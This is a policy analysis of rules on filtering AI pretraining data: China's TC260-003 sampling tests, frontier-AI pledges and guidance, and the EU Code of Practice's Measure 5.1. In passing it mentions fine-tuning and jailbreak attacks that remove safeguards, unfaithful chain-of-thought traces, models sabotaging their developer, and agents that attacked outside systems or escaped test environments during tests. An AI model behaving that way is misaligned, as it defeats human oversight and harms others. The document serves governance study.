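After adding other sources and filtering everything, the company has 10 million documents. Reviewers read 4,000 of them and find 120 that should not be there, a pass rate of 97%, which is enough for this test. Software then checks a million documents and flags 25,000. That is a pass rate of 97.5%, which is too low because the software test has a higher threshold. The company filters the data more strictly and repeats both tests. The reviewers' sample passes again, and the software flags 15,000 of a million documents, which is few enough to pass. If the software's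 sample is representative, the corpus still contains about 150,000 documents that the software would flag.

A company can therefore pass the tests with a fair amount of prohibited material still in its training data, even though TC260-003 directs companies to filter out all of it. TC260-003 also sets detailed requirements for the keyword list and classifier used in the automated test, but doesn't require them to differ from those used for filtering. A company that used the same classifier and threshold for both would be almost certain to pass, so the manual sample is probably the more informative check.

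The 2025 standard applies the final tests separately to text, images, audio and video. It keeps the 5% limit and the duty to filter in its main text, but moves the 96% and 98% pass rates, which are requirements in TC260-003, to an appendix labelled "for reference".

### Which content counts, and who checks it

Both documents list 31 risks. Of these, 29 make up the main definition of illegal and harmful information:

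- Eight come under violations of "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, separatism, promotion of terrorism, pornography, and false and harmful information.
- Nine are forms of discrimination.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven concern other people's rights, including privacy and reputation.

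The remaining two are inaccurate and unreliable content in sensitive services such as medical information.

The list does not include knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Some of it might fall under broader items, such as endangering national security or "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", but an ordinary virology paper probably would not. Under TC260-003's general provisions, companies should pay attention to the possibility that AI could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. That instruction has no threshold or sampling test, and the 2025 standard's requirements include no similar passage. The 2025 standard refers readers to a companion document, GB/T 45652, for more on the security of pretraining and fine-tuning data.

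Under TC260-003, a company may assess itself or hire an outside agency. It records whether it meets each provision and submits the report when it files its service with the authorities. If it assesses itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for the overall assessment and for its legal part must sign the report. Self-assessment is not an independent check, but the signatures make named managers answerable for the result, which none of the 2024 pledges do.

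It is also unclear how binding the newer document is. A standards seller lists *GB/T 45654-2025* as a "recommended" national standard. In the introduction to its English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says it is unclear whether the stricter measures can be enforced, given how competitive the Chinese AI industry is and how quickly companies release new models.

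### Comparing the two

| Point | Sexual imagery | China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Named | Yes, in both sets of 2024 pledges. | Yes, with suggested methods. |
| Reported | Yes, in very uneven detail. | Yes, to the authorities when a company files its service. |
| Credited | Partly. OpenAI listed filtering among the safeguards it needed to release DALL·E 2 widely. | Yes. The results count towards the overall conclusion of the safety assessment. |
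| Required | By voluntary pledge, with conditions such as "when appropriate". | Yes in TC260-003, though the 2025 standard is formally "recommended". |
| Verified | Outsiders checked LAION-5B. Thorn did not audit the companies' reports. | An outside assessment is optional under TC260-003. |

Before AI developers needed to filter either kind of content, child-protection organisations had catalogued abuse images, and Chinese regulations on online content had listed types of illegal and harmful information. These existing definitions make it easier for regulators to ask about filtering. For example, the EU's template for describing training data includes a question on removing illegal content.

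Dangerous capability is harder to define item by item. Possessing a single abuse image is generally a crime, whatever a model might learn from it, so it makes sense to look for individual images. The ability to make a pathogen more dangerous could come from many papers that are each lawful and useful to medicine. Whether any one paper is harmful depends on what else the model has learned and what a user wants to do.

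Image generators can also create something illegal by combining lawful material, which is why the Safety by Design principles cover images of children alongside adult sexual content. But developers can reduce that risk by removing the adult content, as Mistral AI reports doing with nudity, and most commercial products will be little worse for it. Doing the same for biological weapons might involve removing a large part of the biology in the training data.

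China's list also includes some very vague categories, such as "false and harmful information", so a government can require filtering without a precise definition of what to filter. It could add dangerous biology to such a list and require companies to sample for it, but it would learn little about the resulting model from the pass rate. O'Brien and colleagues' more selective filter removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. If those were the only prohibited documents, the unfiltered corpus would have scored about 99% and passed both Chinese tests.

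## Voluntary commitments and shared guidance on frontier risks, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, governments have drawn up several sets of voluntary commitments on the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. None commits companies to removing dangerous knowledge from their pretraining data. Guidance from governments, industry bodies and researchers has been more favourable to such filtering. The UK government suggested it in October 2023, and by July 2026 an international group of researchers considered it the hardest safeguard to remove from an open-weight model.

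### The first commitments

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists six practices that many of these companies had agreed to: testing models for dangerous behaviour, sharing information about them, securing their weights, accepting reports of vulnerabilities, marking AI-generated material, and researching the risks. The government suggested control of training data as one of two measures beyond these six, because it thought managing the risks would probably take more than companies had promised.

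The G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October, as part of the Hiroshima Process. Its provisions on training data mainly encourage developers to manage data quality to limit harmful bias, and to protect personal data and intellectual property. The code separately encourages developers to assess whether their systems could make it easier to build CBRN weapons, but it does not connect this risk to training data. A company could present data filtering as part of its response to the weapons risk, but it could also follow the code without filtering.

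The OECD, an intergovernmental body that works on economic policy, later turned the code into a questionnaire for companies to answer in public. Its questions about training data are also mainly about quality and bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) notes substantial variation among the resulting reports and attributes it to differences in companies' practices and priorities and to the early stage of the field. A developer could use its answers to report a weapons filter, but could also answer every question without mentioning one.

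### The UK's advice on auditing data

The UK government published its paper on 27 October 2023, a few days before it hosted the first AI Safety Summit. It had asked companies to publish their safety policies in time for the summit. It intended the paper as a menu of practices that would help people understand those policies, and did not mandate any of the practices.

The part on "data input controls and audits" describes how a developer would search its datasets before training a model, looking for information that might give the model dangerous capabilities, such as material on making weapons. Classifiers would do most of the searching, and people would check the results. The government recommends consulting outside experts, such as biosecurity specialists, who may recognise material that others would miss. The developer would then remove harmful data "where appropriate" and document what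 the audit found. The advice covers both pretraining data and fine-tuning datasets, including those that customers use to adapt a model.

An audit can be useful even if the developer removes nothing. Before training there is no model to test, so the data is some of the only direct evidence of what the model will be able to do. If later tests reveal a dangerous capability, the developer can use the audit to assess how much the data contributed. A company that recorded its audit and filtering in a risk assessment before training might also be able to cite that record as evidence that filtering contributed to the model's low score on a later weapons test.

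The government warned that a model may still work out or discover information that the developer excluded from its training data. It treated data curation as an additional layer of defence alongside fine-tuning and content filters. It also suggested keeping some harmful data for other uses, such as training a model on labelled examples to refuse related requests.

The paper went further on verification than any of the commitments. It recommended inviting independent parties to audit the data and sharing the more sensitive findings with regulators. Because training data is valuable intellectual property, the paper suggested that auditors could use privacy-preserving access or synthetic datasets that leave out sensitive information. Synthetic data would be a poor way to check a weapons filter, because the auditor needs to know what remains in the real data, so privacy-preserving access seems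 more promising.

### Seoul and the White House Accord

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul in May 2024, led to many of today's safety frameworks. Each company promised to define thresholds for intolerable risk and to explain how it would stay within them. The text gives changing a system's behavior and protecting unreleased model weights as examples of mitigations, but not filtering pretraining data. Companies also agreed to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", which is when they would have to decide whether to filter. Each company chooses its own mitigations, so whether filtering counts as one depends on its framework.

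The newest commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and only a page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's summary. It has four layers, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

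- Internal controls to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as intended) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats.
- An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator to make its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board to oversee the other layers.

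None of the layers mentions training data. The words "during training" refer to monitoring a model as it learns, not to choosing the data it learns from. A company could train on unfiltered data and still meet the first layer by measuring the model's knowledge of biology at regular intervals during training.

### "Capability limitation"

*Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, published by the Frontier Model Forum in June 2025, described the mitigations that the Forum's members were using or researching. The Forum is an industry body for frontier developers, so its account is useful evidence of how these companies regard filtering.

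It sorts mitigations into five classes. "Capability limitation" aims to keep a model from having dangerous knowledge or abilities at all. The other four cover training the model to behave well, detecting misuse, restricting who can use the model and for what, and helping people outside the company defend themselves.

Filtering is one of three methods of capability limitation. Another is unlearning, which the Forum warns may be reversed by fine-tuning on a small dataset. The third is distillation, in which developers train a new model on the outputs of an existing one. The Forum's hypothetical example is a specialised model that is excellent at medical diagnosis but lacks the knowledge to help with biological weapons. A developer would need many such models to cover different uses, and it is unclear how well the missing capabilities would stay missing. The Forum calls unlearning and distillation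 "exploratory" but not filtering, which suggests that it considers filtering somewhat more established.

Even so, the Forum attaches several limits to filtering:

- **Dual use.** The Forum believes that removing all text with both peaceful and dangerous uses would severely reduce a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security.
- **Inference.** A model might combine general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a dangerous synthesis, although neither subject is a problem alone.
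- **Restoration.** A user can put the missing knowledge back through fine-tuning or by including it in a prompt.

The Forum concludes that developers should combine filtering with other mitigations. It says they currently rely more on measures that take effect after deployment, because they can implement and assess these more reliably.

O'Brien and colleagues' results, which came out two months later, somewhat qualify the point about fine-tuning. The other two limits still apply.

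Timing also limits the role of filtering in safety frameworks, because the Forum's members choose mitigations after testing a model's capabilities. To filter the pretraining data in time, a company would have to predict before training that the model was likely to cross a capability threshold. This is plausible, because the Forum reports that some organisations already use risk forecasts to plan when their mitigations should be ready.

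### Safety at the source

Other industries tend to rank safety measures in the opposite order. If a factory machine could crush a worker's hand, the manufacturer should first try to design the machine so that a hand cannot reach the moving parts. If some danger remains, the manufacturer should add a guard, and only then rely on a warning label. The reasoning is that a safe design is likely to stay safe, while guards can fail and workers may ignore labels.

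Ziosi and colleagues take this hierarchy from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to safety standards, and apply it to frontier AI. Filtering comes closest to safe design because it acts on the data the model learns from, so they discuss it before changes to the trained model, monitoring and guardrails around it, and information for others. By this logic, the companies that the Forum describes are relying on guards before they have done what they can to make the design safer.

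However, Ziosi and colleagues doubt that filtering is reliable enough for the place the hierarchy would give it. Its value depends on whether it can deliver "reliable and demonstrable risk reduction in practice", and it has worked better at limiting models' scientific knowledge than at limiting tendencies such as toxicity. A developer may not know in advance which kind of problem it faces. This undermines the hierarchy, which depends on people being able to rank measures by how well they expect them to work.

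This is a good objection to relying on filtering for every risk. It is weaker for biological weapons, where the experiments are most encouraging, and the hierarchy allows a company to both filter and add guards. A more basic difficulty is that a model with a search tool may retrieve what the filter removed, whereas a machine with no reachable moving parts will stay that way.

Ziosi and colleagues class the problem as a challenge to established risk management rather than a failure by companies to apply an agreed method. They list developers' pretraining and data curation teams among those best placed to solve it. Few of the other documents discussed here address those teams so directly.

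### What the expert reports conclude

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, Bengio and colleagues call filtering an effective mitigation against "some undesired capabilities" and consider it promising for open-weight models. They list practical difficulties, including the many languages on the internet and the need for context to judge whether some texts are harmful. They caution that filtering may also affect useful capabilities, and they identify a gap in the evidence on how well safeguards for open-weight models work in practice.

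The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, supports filtering more strongly. Some of the contributors work at leading American and Chinese developers. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe the curation and filtering of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". They recommend research on shareable filters for weapons-related content and child sexual abuse material. They argue that such filters are easy to share and that no developer gains from having this content in its data, so even competitors have an interest in cooperating.

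That argument is convincing for step-by-step instructions for making a weapon, but less so for the much larger body of dual-use science, where a developer that filters heavily may end up with a worse product than a rival that doesn't. Sharing a filter is also risky, because a classifier that recognises weapons-related documents could help someone collect them. The UK government had warned that techniques for finding dangerous information can be misused. Developers might have to share filters privately, or share only the methods for building them.

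The Singapore Consensus also acknowledges that experiments on pretraining data are expensive, prone to error and slow to give results. It considers it an open question which capabilities filtering works against. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* tentatively suggests that filtering seems to give durable protection when it covers an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it covers a niche scientific topic. If the knowledge needed for a weapon is a niche topic within biology, a developer might have to remove much more of the surrounding science to get a lasting effect.

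Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote the most recent guidance, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a company that releases open-weight models. They call training data curation the "leading candidate" among measures a developer can take before a model exists. They also divide models into green, yellow and red zones by risk. In the yellow zone, a restricted or staged release is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms have taken suitable upstream measures. Filtering could be one of these measures, so a company following the framework could count it in favour of a release, although the framework does not require it.

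In their chapter on evaluating risk, Tse and colleagues describe safety training as the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. This is not entirely consistent with the next chapter, where they recommend filtering, which continues to apply too. They also claim that filtering does not reduce performance on unrelated tasks. The experimental results on general benchmarks broadly support this, but they do not settle how much filtering affects performance in biology.

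Agreement between these reports is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they rely heavily on the same few experiments, particularly the one by O'Brien and colleagues, and several share a contributor. Stephen Casper, a co-author of that experiment, was also a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, a member of the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a co-author with Ziosi. He also gave feedback on the framework by Tse and colleagues. This overlap is unsurprising in a small field, and the reports had other contributors and reviewers. But if the result from O'Brien and colleagues did not hold for larger models, most of these conclusions would need revising.

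### Growing recognition, few obligations

| Date | Document | Type | Filtering of dangerous knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House commitments | Pledge | Absent |
| October 2023 | G7 code of conduct | Voluntary code | Absent; covers data quality, bias, privacy and intellectual property |
| October 2023 | UK government paper | Guidance | Suggested as an extra layer |
| May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Pledge | Absent; companies choose their own mitigations |
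| June 2025 | Frontier Model Forum report | Industry guidance | Described, with advice not to use it alone |
| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Scientific review | Effective against some capabilities |
| April 2026 | Ziosi and colleagues | Research agenda | First in principle, but not yet reliable |
| July 2026 | Singapore Consensus | Research agenda | Hardest safeguard to strip out of open-weight models |
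| September 2026 | White House Accord | Pledge | Absent |
| November 2026 | Tse and colleagues | Guidance | Leading measure before development |

Recognition of data filtering has therefore grown within the guidance, especially for open-weight models, but has not spread to the pledges. By contrast, several of the same companies explicitly promised in 2024 to keep sexual abuse imagery out of their training data. One reason may be that the best evidence on filtering out weapons knowledge dates only from August 2025. Companies may also prefer promises that leave them free to choose their methods. The 2026 accord is fairly specific about who should check a company's controls, but largely leaves the choice of controls to the company.

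There appears to be no public case of anyone holding a signatory to a passage about filtering dangerous knowledge. The pledges contain no such passage, and nobody signs the guidance. Outside checks have been limited even where companies have made firm promises. Bengio and colleagues say external assessments of safety frameworks are scarce because most frameworks are new, public information is lacking, and there are no standard audits.

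If a company listed its pretraining filter among its internal controls, its external auditor under the accord would presumably have to assess whether the filter worked. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method and creates no common auditor, so one company's auditor might examine the training data while another's looked only at the finished model. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, and accept that it may eventually make sense to write the accord's steps into law. A law based on the current steps would require companies to monitor and audit their models, but not to filter their data.

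## The EU Code of Practice: filtering as an example of a safety mitigation

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives filtering a firmer place than any of the pledges on frontier risks do, because companies sign it to show that they comply with a binding law and because "filtering and cleaning training data" comes first in its list of example safety mitigations. It is less clear whether a signatory can do nothing about its training data. That probably depends on whether the company keeps its model on its own servers or lets anyone download it.

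### Who has signed, and what they gain

The Code covers safety mitigations in its Safety and Security chapter, available from the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The chapter applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. According to Georgetown University's CSET (2025), these are currently models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), including older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

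Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act is fairly vague about how to do this, so the chapter sets out ten commitments and breaks them down into more specific "measures". These duties also apply to open-source models with systemic risk. The Act relaxes some documentation duties for open-source models, but not for those with systemic risk, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes.

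According to the Commission, companies that sign the Code have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. CSET calls this a "presumption of conformity", which is somewhat too strong because, according to the Code, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) notes that companies may also use other appropriate methods, but they then have to show that those methods are adequate.

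In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Many of the smaller signatories probably have no model large enough for that chapter to apply.

Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI are not on the list of signatories, and CSET reports that Meta had said it would not sign. These companies are known for releasing open-weight models, for which filtering is most useful. The AI Act still binds them if they place such models on the EU market, and CSET suggests that the Code indicates how much rigour the EU might expect from companies that choose their own methods.

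### The wording of Measure 5.1

In Commitment 5 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), signatories promise appropriate safety mitigations throughout the model lifecycle, so that the systemic risks are acceptable. Its single measure, 5.1, requires mitigations to be appropriate, "including sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Signatories must also take into account how they release and distribute the model.

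The Code then lists eight examples of mitigations. The entry on filtering gives the example of data "that might result in undesirable model propensities such as unfaithful chain-of-thought traces". A chain-of-thought trace is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The trace is unfaithful if it does not reflect how the model actually reached the answer, which is a problem for developers who read these traces for signs of deception.

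The illustration is therefore about what a model tends to do rather than dangerous knowledge, for which the experimental evidence for filtering is stronger. It also applies beyond pretraining, because developers often use written-out reasoning in post-training. A company could clean only its fine-tuning examples and still be doing what the entry describes.

Even so, the entry covers weapons knowledge, because the example after "e.g." does not limit its scope. The risk that a model could enable CBRN attacks is one of four that every signatory must assess. The other three are loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

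The choice of example may partly reflect timing. The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to 10 July 2025, more than two months late. O'Brien and colleagues released their results on filtering biological knowledge the following month. But timing can't be the whole explanation, since the UK government had already suggested in 2023 that training data be audited for weapons material.

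### The case for a free choice

The Code's wording strongly suggests that signatories may choose any suitable mitigations and need not filter their training data. Measure 5.1 calls its eight listed mitigations "examples" and joins them with "and/or". The list also does not use the word "including", which the chapter's glossary defines as introducing the minimum required.

A company that offers its model only through its own servers can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, screen users' inputs and the model's outputs, and give only vetted customers access to the riskiest capabilities. If these safeguards hold up in testing, the company has a good case that it has met Measure 5.1 without filtering its pretraining data.

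However, the same definition makes robustness compulsory. Measure 5.1 introduces robustness with "including", so a mitigation that fails easily under attack is not "appropriate" in the Code's sense. This requirement matters much more for a company that releases its model's weights.

### What is left when the weights are public

Most of the eight examples depend on the developer controlling how people use the model. The table shows how well each would probably work against someone who has downloaded the model and wants to misuse it.

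| Example in Measure 5.1 | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filtering and cleaning training data | Stays in place, though fine-tuning or information in the prompt can restore some of what is missing |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs | The user can run the model without it |
| Changing the model's behaviour, such as training it to refuse | The user can undo it with a little fine-tuning |
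| Staging access | Works only until the release |
| Tools that help others reduce the risk | May help defenders, but the model keeps its abilities |
| Quantitative safety guarantees | Useful in principle, but still largely a research aim |
| Safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as identification for models | Depends on the user's cooperation |
| Other emerging mitigations | Depends on the method |

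Of the better-established methods, only filtering is likely to keep much of its effect. The chapter's testing rules give signatories another reason to filter. When they evaluate a model, they must match the techniques realistic attackers would use to bring out its abilities, and they must test mitigations more thoroughly when their decision depends more on them. For an open-weight model, that should include fine-tuning it on dangerous material. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering withstood far more of this fine-tuning than safeguards added in post-training.

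A developer of open-weight models could still avoid filtering. Signatories have considerable freedom to define their own "systemic risk tiers", the levels of capability at which they need stronger protection. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. If an unfiltered model falls below the relevant tier, the developer may conclude that the risk is acceptable. The developer could also keep the weights private.

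Filtering may not be robust enough either, since Maiwald and colleagues think an attack could be cheap. If the AI Office took that view, filtering would not solve the developer's problem. Measure 4.2 lets signatories proceed with a release only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable, so the developer could not release the model openly.

Filtering therefore comes close to being a duty only in a fairly narrow case. The developer must want to publish the weights of a very large model, the model must be dangerous enough to need protection if trained on unfiltered data, and filtering must be able to reduce the risk enough. In that case, nothing else on the list seems likely to satisfy Measure 5.1. The AI Office does not appear to have tested this argument in any public decision.

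### Clauses that could raise the standard

The measures that count as "appropriate" could also change as practice changes. The glossary defines an appropriate measure as one that is "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, whether it comes from best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice is what providers of these models accept as the best method at a given time, while the state of the art goes beyond that to "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology".

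Under these definitions, filtering could become an expected safeguard in two ways. It would become best practice if companies came to accept it among themselves, or the state of the art if researchers established it as the leading method, even if few companies used it. The Singapore Consensus's assessment of filtering is reasonable evidence that it is already the state of the art for open-weight models.

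According to the chapter's introductory recitals, which guide interpretation, appropriate measures will "often" require at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. However, the measures on evaluating models and modelling risks expressly require state-of-the-art methods, while Measure 5.1 requires only appropriate mitigations. A company that didn't want to filter could argue that the difference is deliberate.

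Recital (f) comes closest to describing a good weapons filter. It encourages targeted methods that reduce a risk while keeping useful abilities, and acknowledges that this precision takes more technical effort. Its example is reducing biosecurity risks without unduly harming biomedical capabilities. The token-level filtering that Rathi and Radford tested fits this description well, but so would a successful unlearning method. The recital also recognises alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently, so it doesn't favour filtering.

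The Code's planning requirements could matter more than any of these definitions. Under Measure 1.1, a company's framework must describe the mitigations it would need at each risk tier. The company must also estimate, with reasons, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. Suppose a company estimates a 70% chance that a model will reach its next biological tier within nine months. If it plans to release the weights but lists only refusal training and monitoring for that tier, the AI Office could ask how those mitigations would work once other people can modify the model and run it themselves. If it lists a filter, it knows in advance that it needs to build one before training starts.

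Signatories also have a less obvious incentive to filter, because it could exempt a new model from independent outside evaluation for a particular risk. The exemption applies if the model is "similarly safe or safer" for that risk when compared with an earlier model that counts as a safe reference. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. A filter that limited a model's knowledge of biology could help it meet this condition for biological risk. This would reward effective filtering but remove one of the few occasions for an outsider to check the result.

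Two other clauses mention training data directly. Measure 3.1 lists reviews of training data among the methods for gathering information about a risk, and Appendix 4.4 covers checks for signs of tampering. Both are about people or AI systems corrupting the data to sabotage a model, not about dangerous facts in the data. A company that already scans its corpus for tampering could presumably look for weapons material at the same time, but these clauses do not require it to.

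### What companies have to write down

The Code requires more of companies in describing their mitigations than in choosing them. A company that filters its data would have several occasions to report the filtering under the Safety and Security chapter. The separate Transparency chapter covers general documentation of a model.

| Clause | What the company provides | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 7.1 | A high-level account of the training method and data, and how they differ from those of its other models | The AI Office |
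| Measure 7.2 | A detailed justification for judging the risks acceptable, with the conditions under which it would no longer hold | The AI Office |
| Measure 7.3 | A description of all its safety mitigations, how they satisfy Measure 5.1, and their limitations | The AI Office |
| Measure 10.1 | A detailed description of its mitigations, with records of key decisions and reasons for choosing particular methods | The AI Office, on request |
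| Measure 10.2 | A summary, including a high-level description of its mitigations | The public, if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

The first three belong in the Model Report. A company that relies on a filter to reduce biological risk therefore has to explain how well the filter withstands attacks and where it falls short, for example when a user supplies the missing information. Stating that it filtered the data for safety isn't enough. Measure 7.3 also covers new mitigations the company intends to use in future models, so a planned filter should appear in the report.

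None of these clauses requires a company to explain why it left out a safety mitigation. A company that does not filter describes the mitigations it did use and argues that they are enough. Under Measure 10.1, it keeps track of "key decisions" about mitigation, which might include a decision not to filter, but only if the company considered filtering and regarded the decision as key. The justifications in the same measure are for methods the company relies on.

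The rules on security are stricter. The chapter's appendices list specific protections against theft and sabotage, including checks for tampering in training data. A company that departs from one must use an alternative that achieves the same objective and justify it in the Model Report. A signatory therefore has to explain to the AI Office why it skipped the tampering check, but not why it left weapons manuals in the data. The Code could have applied the same "comply or explain" approach to safety mitigations, which would have made every signatory consider filtering without forcing any of them to do it.

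The public may learn very little. Companies can remove details from the published summary of the Model Report if publishing them would weaken a mitigation or reveal sensitive commercial information. A developer could plausibly give both reasons for withholding a filter's keyword list. It need not publish a summary if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. CSET criticises these limits for reducing public scrutiny.

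Independent evaluators might be able to verify a filter, because the chapter entitles them to "relevant training data" as appropriate for the risk and the type of test. They should also get access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations. This is very useful for evaluating refusal training, since they can compare models with and without it. But a filtered model usually has no unfiltered counterpart, so the version with the fewest mitigations would still have been trained on filtered data. The evaluators could measure what the model knows, but they couldn't tell how much the filter contributed.

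On the five points of comparison, the Code names filtering and requires companies that use it as a mitigation to report it, at least to the AI Office. Companies can also cite filtering in the Model Report as one of their reasons for releasing a model. The Code does not expressly require filtering, and it allows outside verification but does not guarantee it.

### METR's example framework

METR, a non-profit that tests the capabilities of AI models, has written a sample of the framework that signatories must adopt. The *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written from the perspective of an imaginary developer and draws mainly on the Code. METR used the Code's third draft for an early version and revised the document in August and November 2025 to follow the final text.

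Both revisions list filtering and cleaning training data among the mitigations that the developer "currently" uses, and both keep the Code's reference to data that may produce undesirable tendencies. They turn the Code's example into something the imaginary company says it does, which is a small but useful step for any real company that copies the text.

METR also links filtering to weapons, which the Code does not. Its sample risk tier for chemical and biological weapons covers models that could significantly help non-experts cause mass casualties. The required mitigations include filtering hazardous chemical and biological data out of the training set. In August, METR cited the study by O'Brien and colleagues, and in November it added the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

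METR's August version says filtering is "to help prevent" a model from reaching the tier. The November version changes "prevent" to "delay", which fits the evidence better because filtered models can still become more capable as they grow.

This wording also avoids the awkwardness of the Code's Measure 1.1, which covers mitigations that a company would need once a model reaches a tier, when it is too late to filter. METR gives filtering its own heading, separate from the steps to take before release, but does not treat it as sufficient. A model that reaches the tier also needs refusal training, monitoring and checks on users' identities, and the developer would not release its weights.

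The sample lists no data filtering for cyberattacks. For models that might sabotage their developer's work, it recommends avoiding pretraining data "that would cause misalignment", but doesn't explain how to identify such data. METR lists the limitations of refusals, monitoring and written safety arguments, but not those of data filtering. Under Measure 7.3, a real company that filtered its data would need to include the limitations of filtering in its Model Report.

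METR does not present the document as advice. METR notes in it that the Code does not prescribe these tiers and mitigations, that the mitigations may not be enough, and that developers should feel free to choose others. In November, METR added that it did not believe the framework was state-of-the-art or reduced risks to acceptable levels. The document is good evidence of how an informed outsider would write filtering into a framework, but it does not bind the AI Office's interpretation of the Code.

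METR's August version could improve on the Code by having companies tell evaluators whether any training or modification had "silently reduced" a model's risk-relevant capabilities. This would seem to cover pretraining filters. If companies disclosed this routinely, an evaluator who saw a low score in biology would at least know that a filter might be responsible.

### Enforcement since August 2026

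The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch, *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*).

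The AI Office used its powers within the month, by sending formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first of them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq describes two sets of requests:

- One set was about safety and security, including independent evaluations and how companies monitor models that are already on the market. The recipients included developers of some of the most advanced models.
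- The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. It asked for those summaries and for details of how the companies comply with copyright law.

As of early December 2026, the requests about training content are the only reported enforcement step that directly concerns training data. They are meant to let copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest find out whether a developer used their material. A company could answer them in full without revealing whether it had removed anything for safety. The requests do show that the AI Office is willing to ask companies what they trained on.

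The Commission's safety inquiries have so far concentrated on AI agents that attacked outside systems during tests. In November 2026, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about such incidents (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The AI Office was still analysing the answers to its first requests. She said that requests for information always come first, but that investigations were possible.

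This focus is understandable. According to cash.ch, Virkkunen thinks today's risks are mainly about cybersecurity and sees help with biological weapons as a more serious danger for the future. But if the AI Office waits until biological risk is more urgent, it will be too late to ask for pretraining data filtering in the models that pose it.

The law is also somewhat unclear on how far the AI Office can look into a company's work before release. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model enters the market, and that experts doubt the Act covers the test incidents. But a Commission official argued that the Act could apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. By mid-October, the Commission had neither found a breach nor imposed a penalty in these cases.

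The dispute is less of an obstacle for filtering. Once a company places a model on the market, the AI Office can ask for documents showing compliance, including those on safety mitigations. According to Mondaq, if the documents are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. For a large open-weight model, it could fine-tune the published weights and check whether dangerous capabilities emerge, without seeing the training data. If they did, the developer would have to explain why its mitigations were appropriate, and could no longer easily avoid explaining why it had not filtered the training data.

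## Rules and indices that ask developers to describe their training data

The AI Act also has rules on documentation, and most of these apply to every general-purpose model, not just the most capable ones. California has a similar law. A developer that filtered its data for weapons knowledge could answer most of the documentation questions truthfully without mentioning the filter, because the questions were written mainly with copyright, privacy and illegal content in mind.

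### The Model Documentation Form

Companies that sign the Code's Transparency chapter agree to document each model by the time they place it on the market, and they can use the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* to do so. They must keep the documentation up to date and retain old versions for ten years. The Act exempts most open-source models from this requirement.

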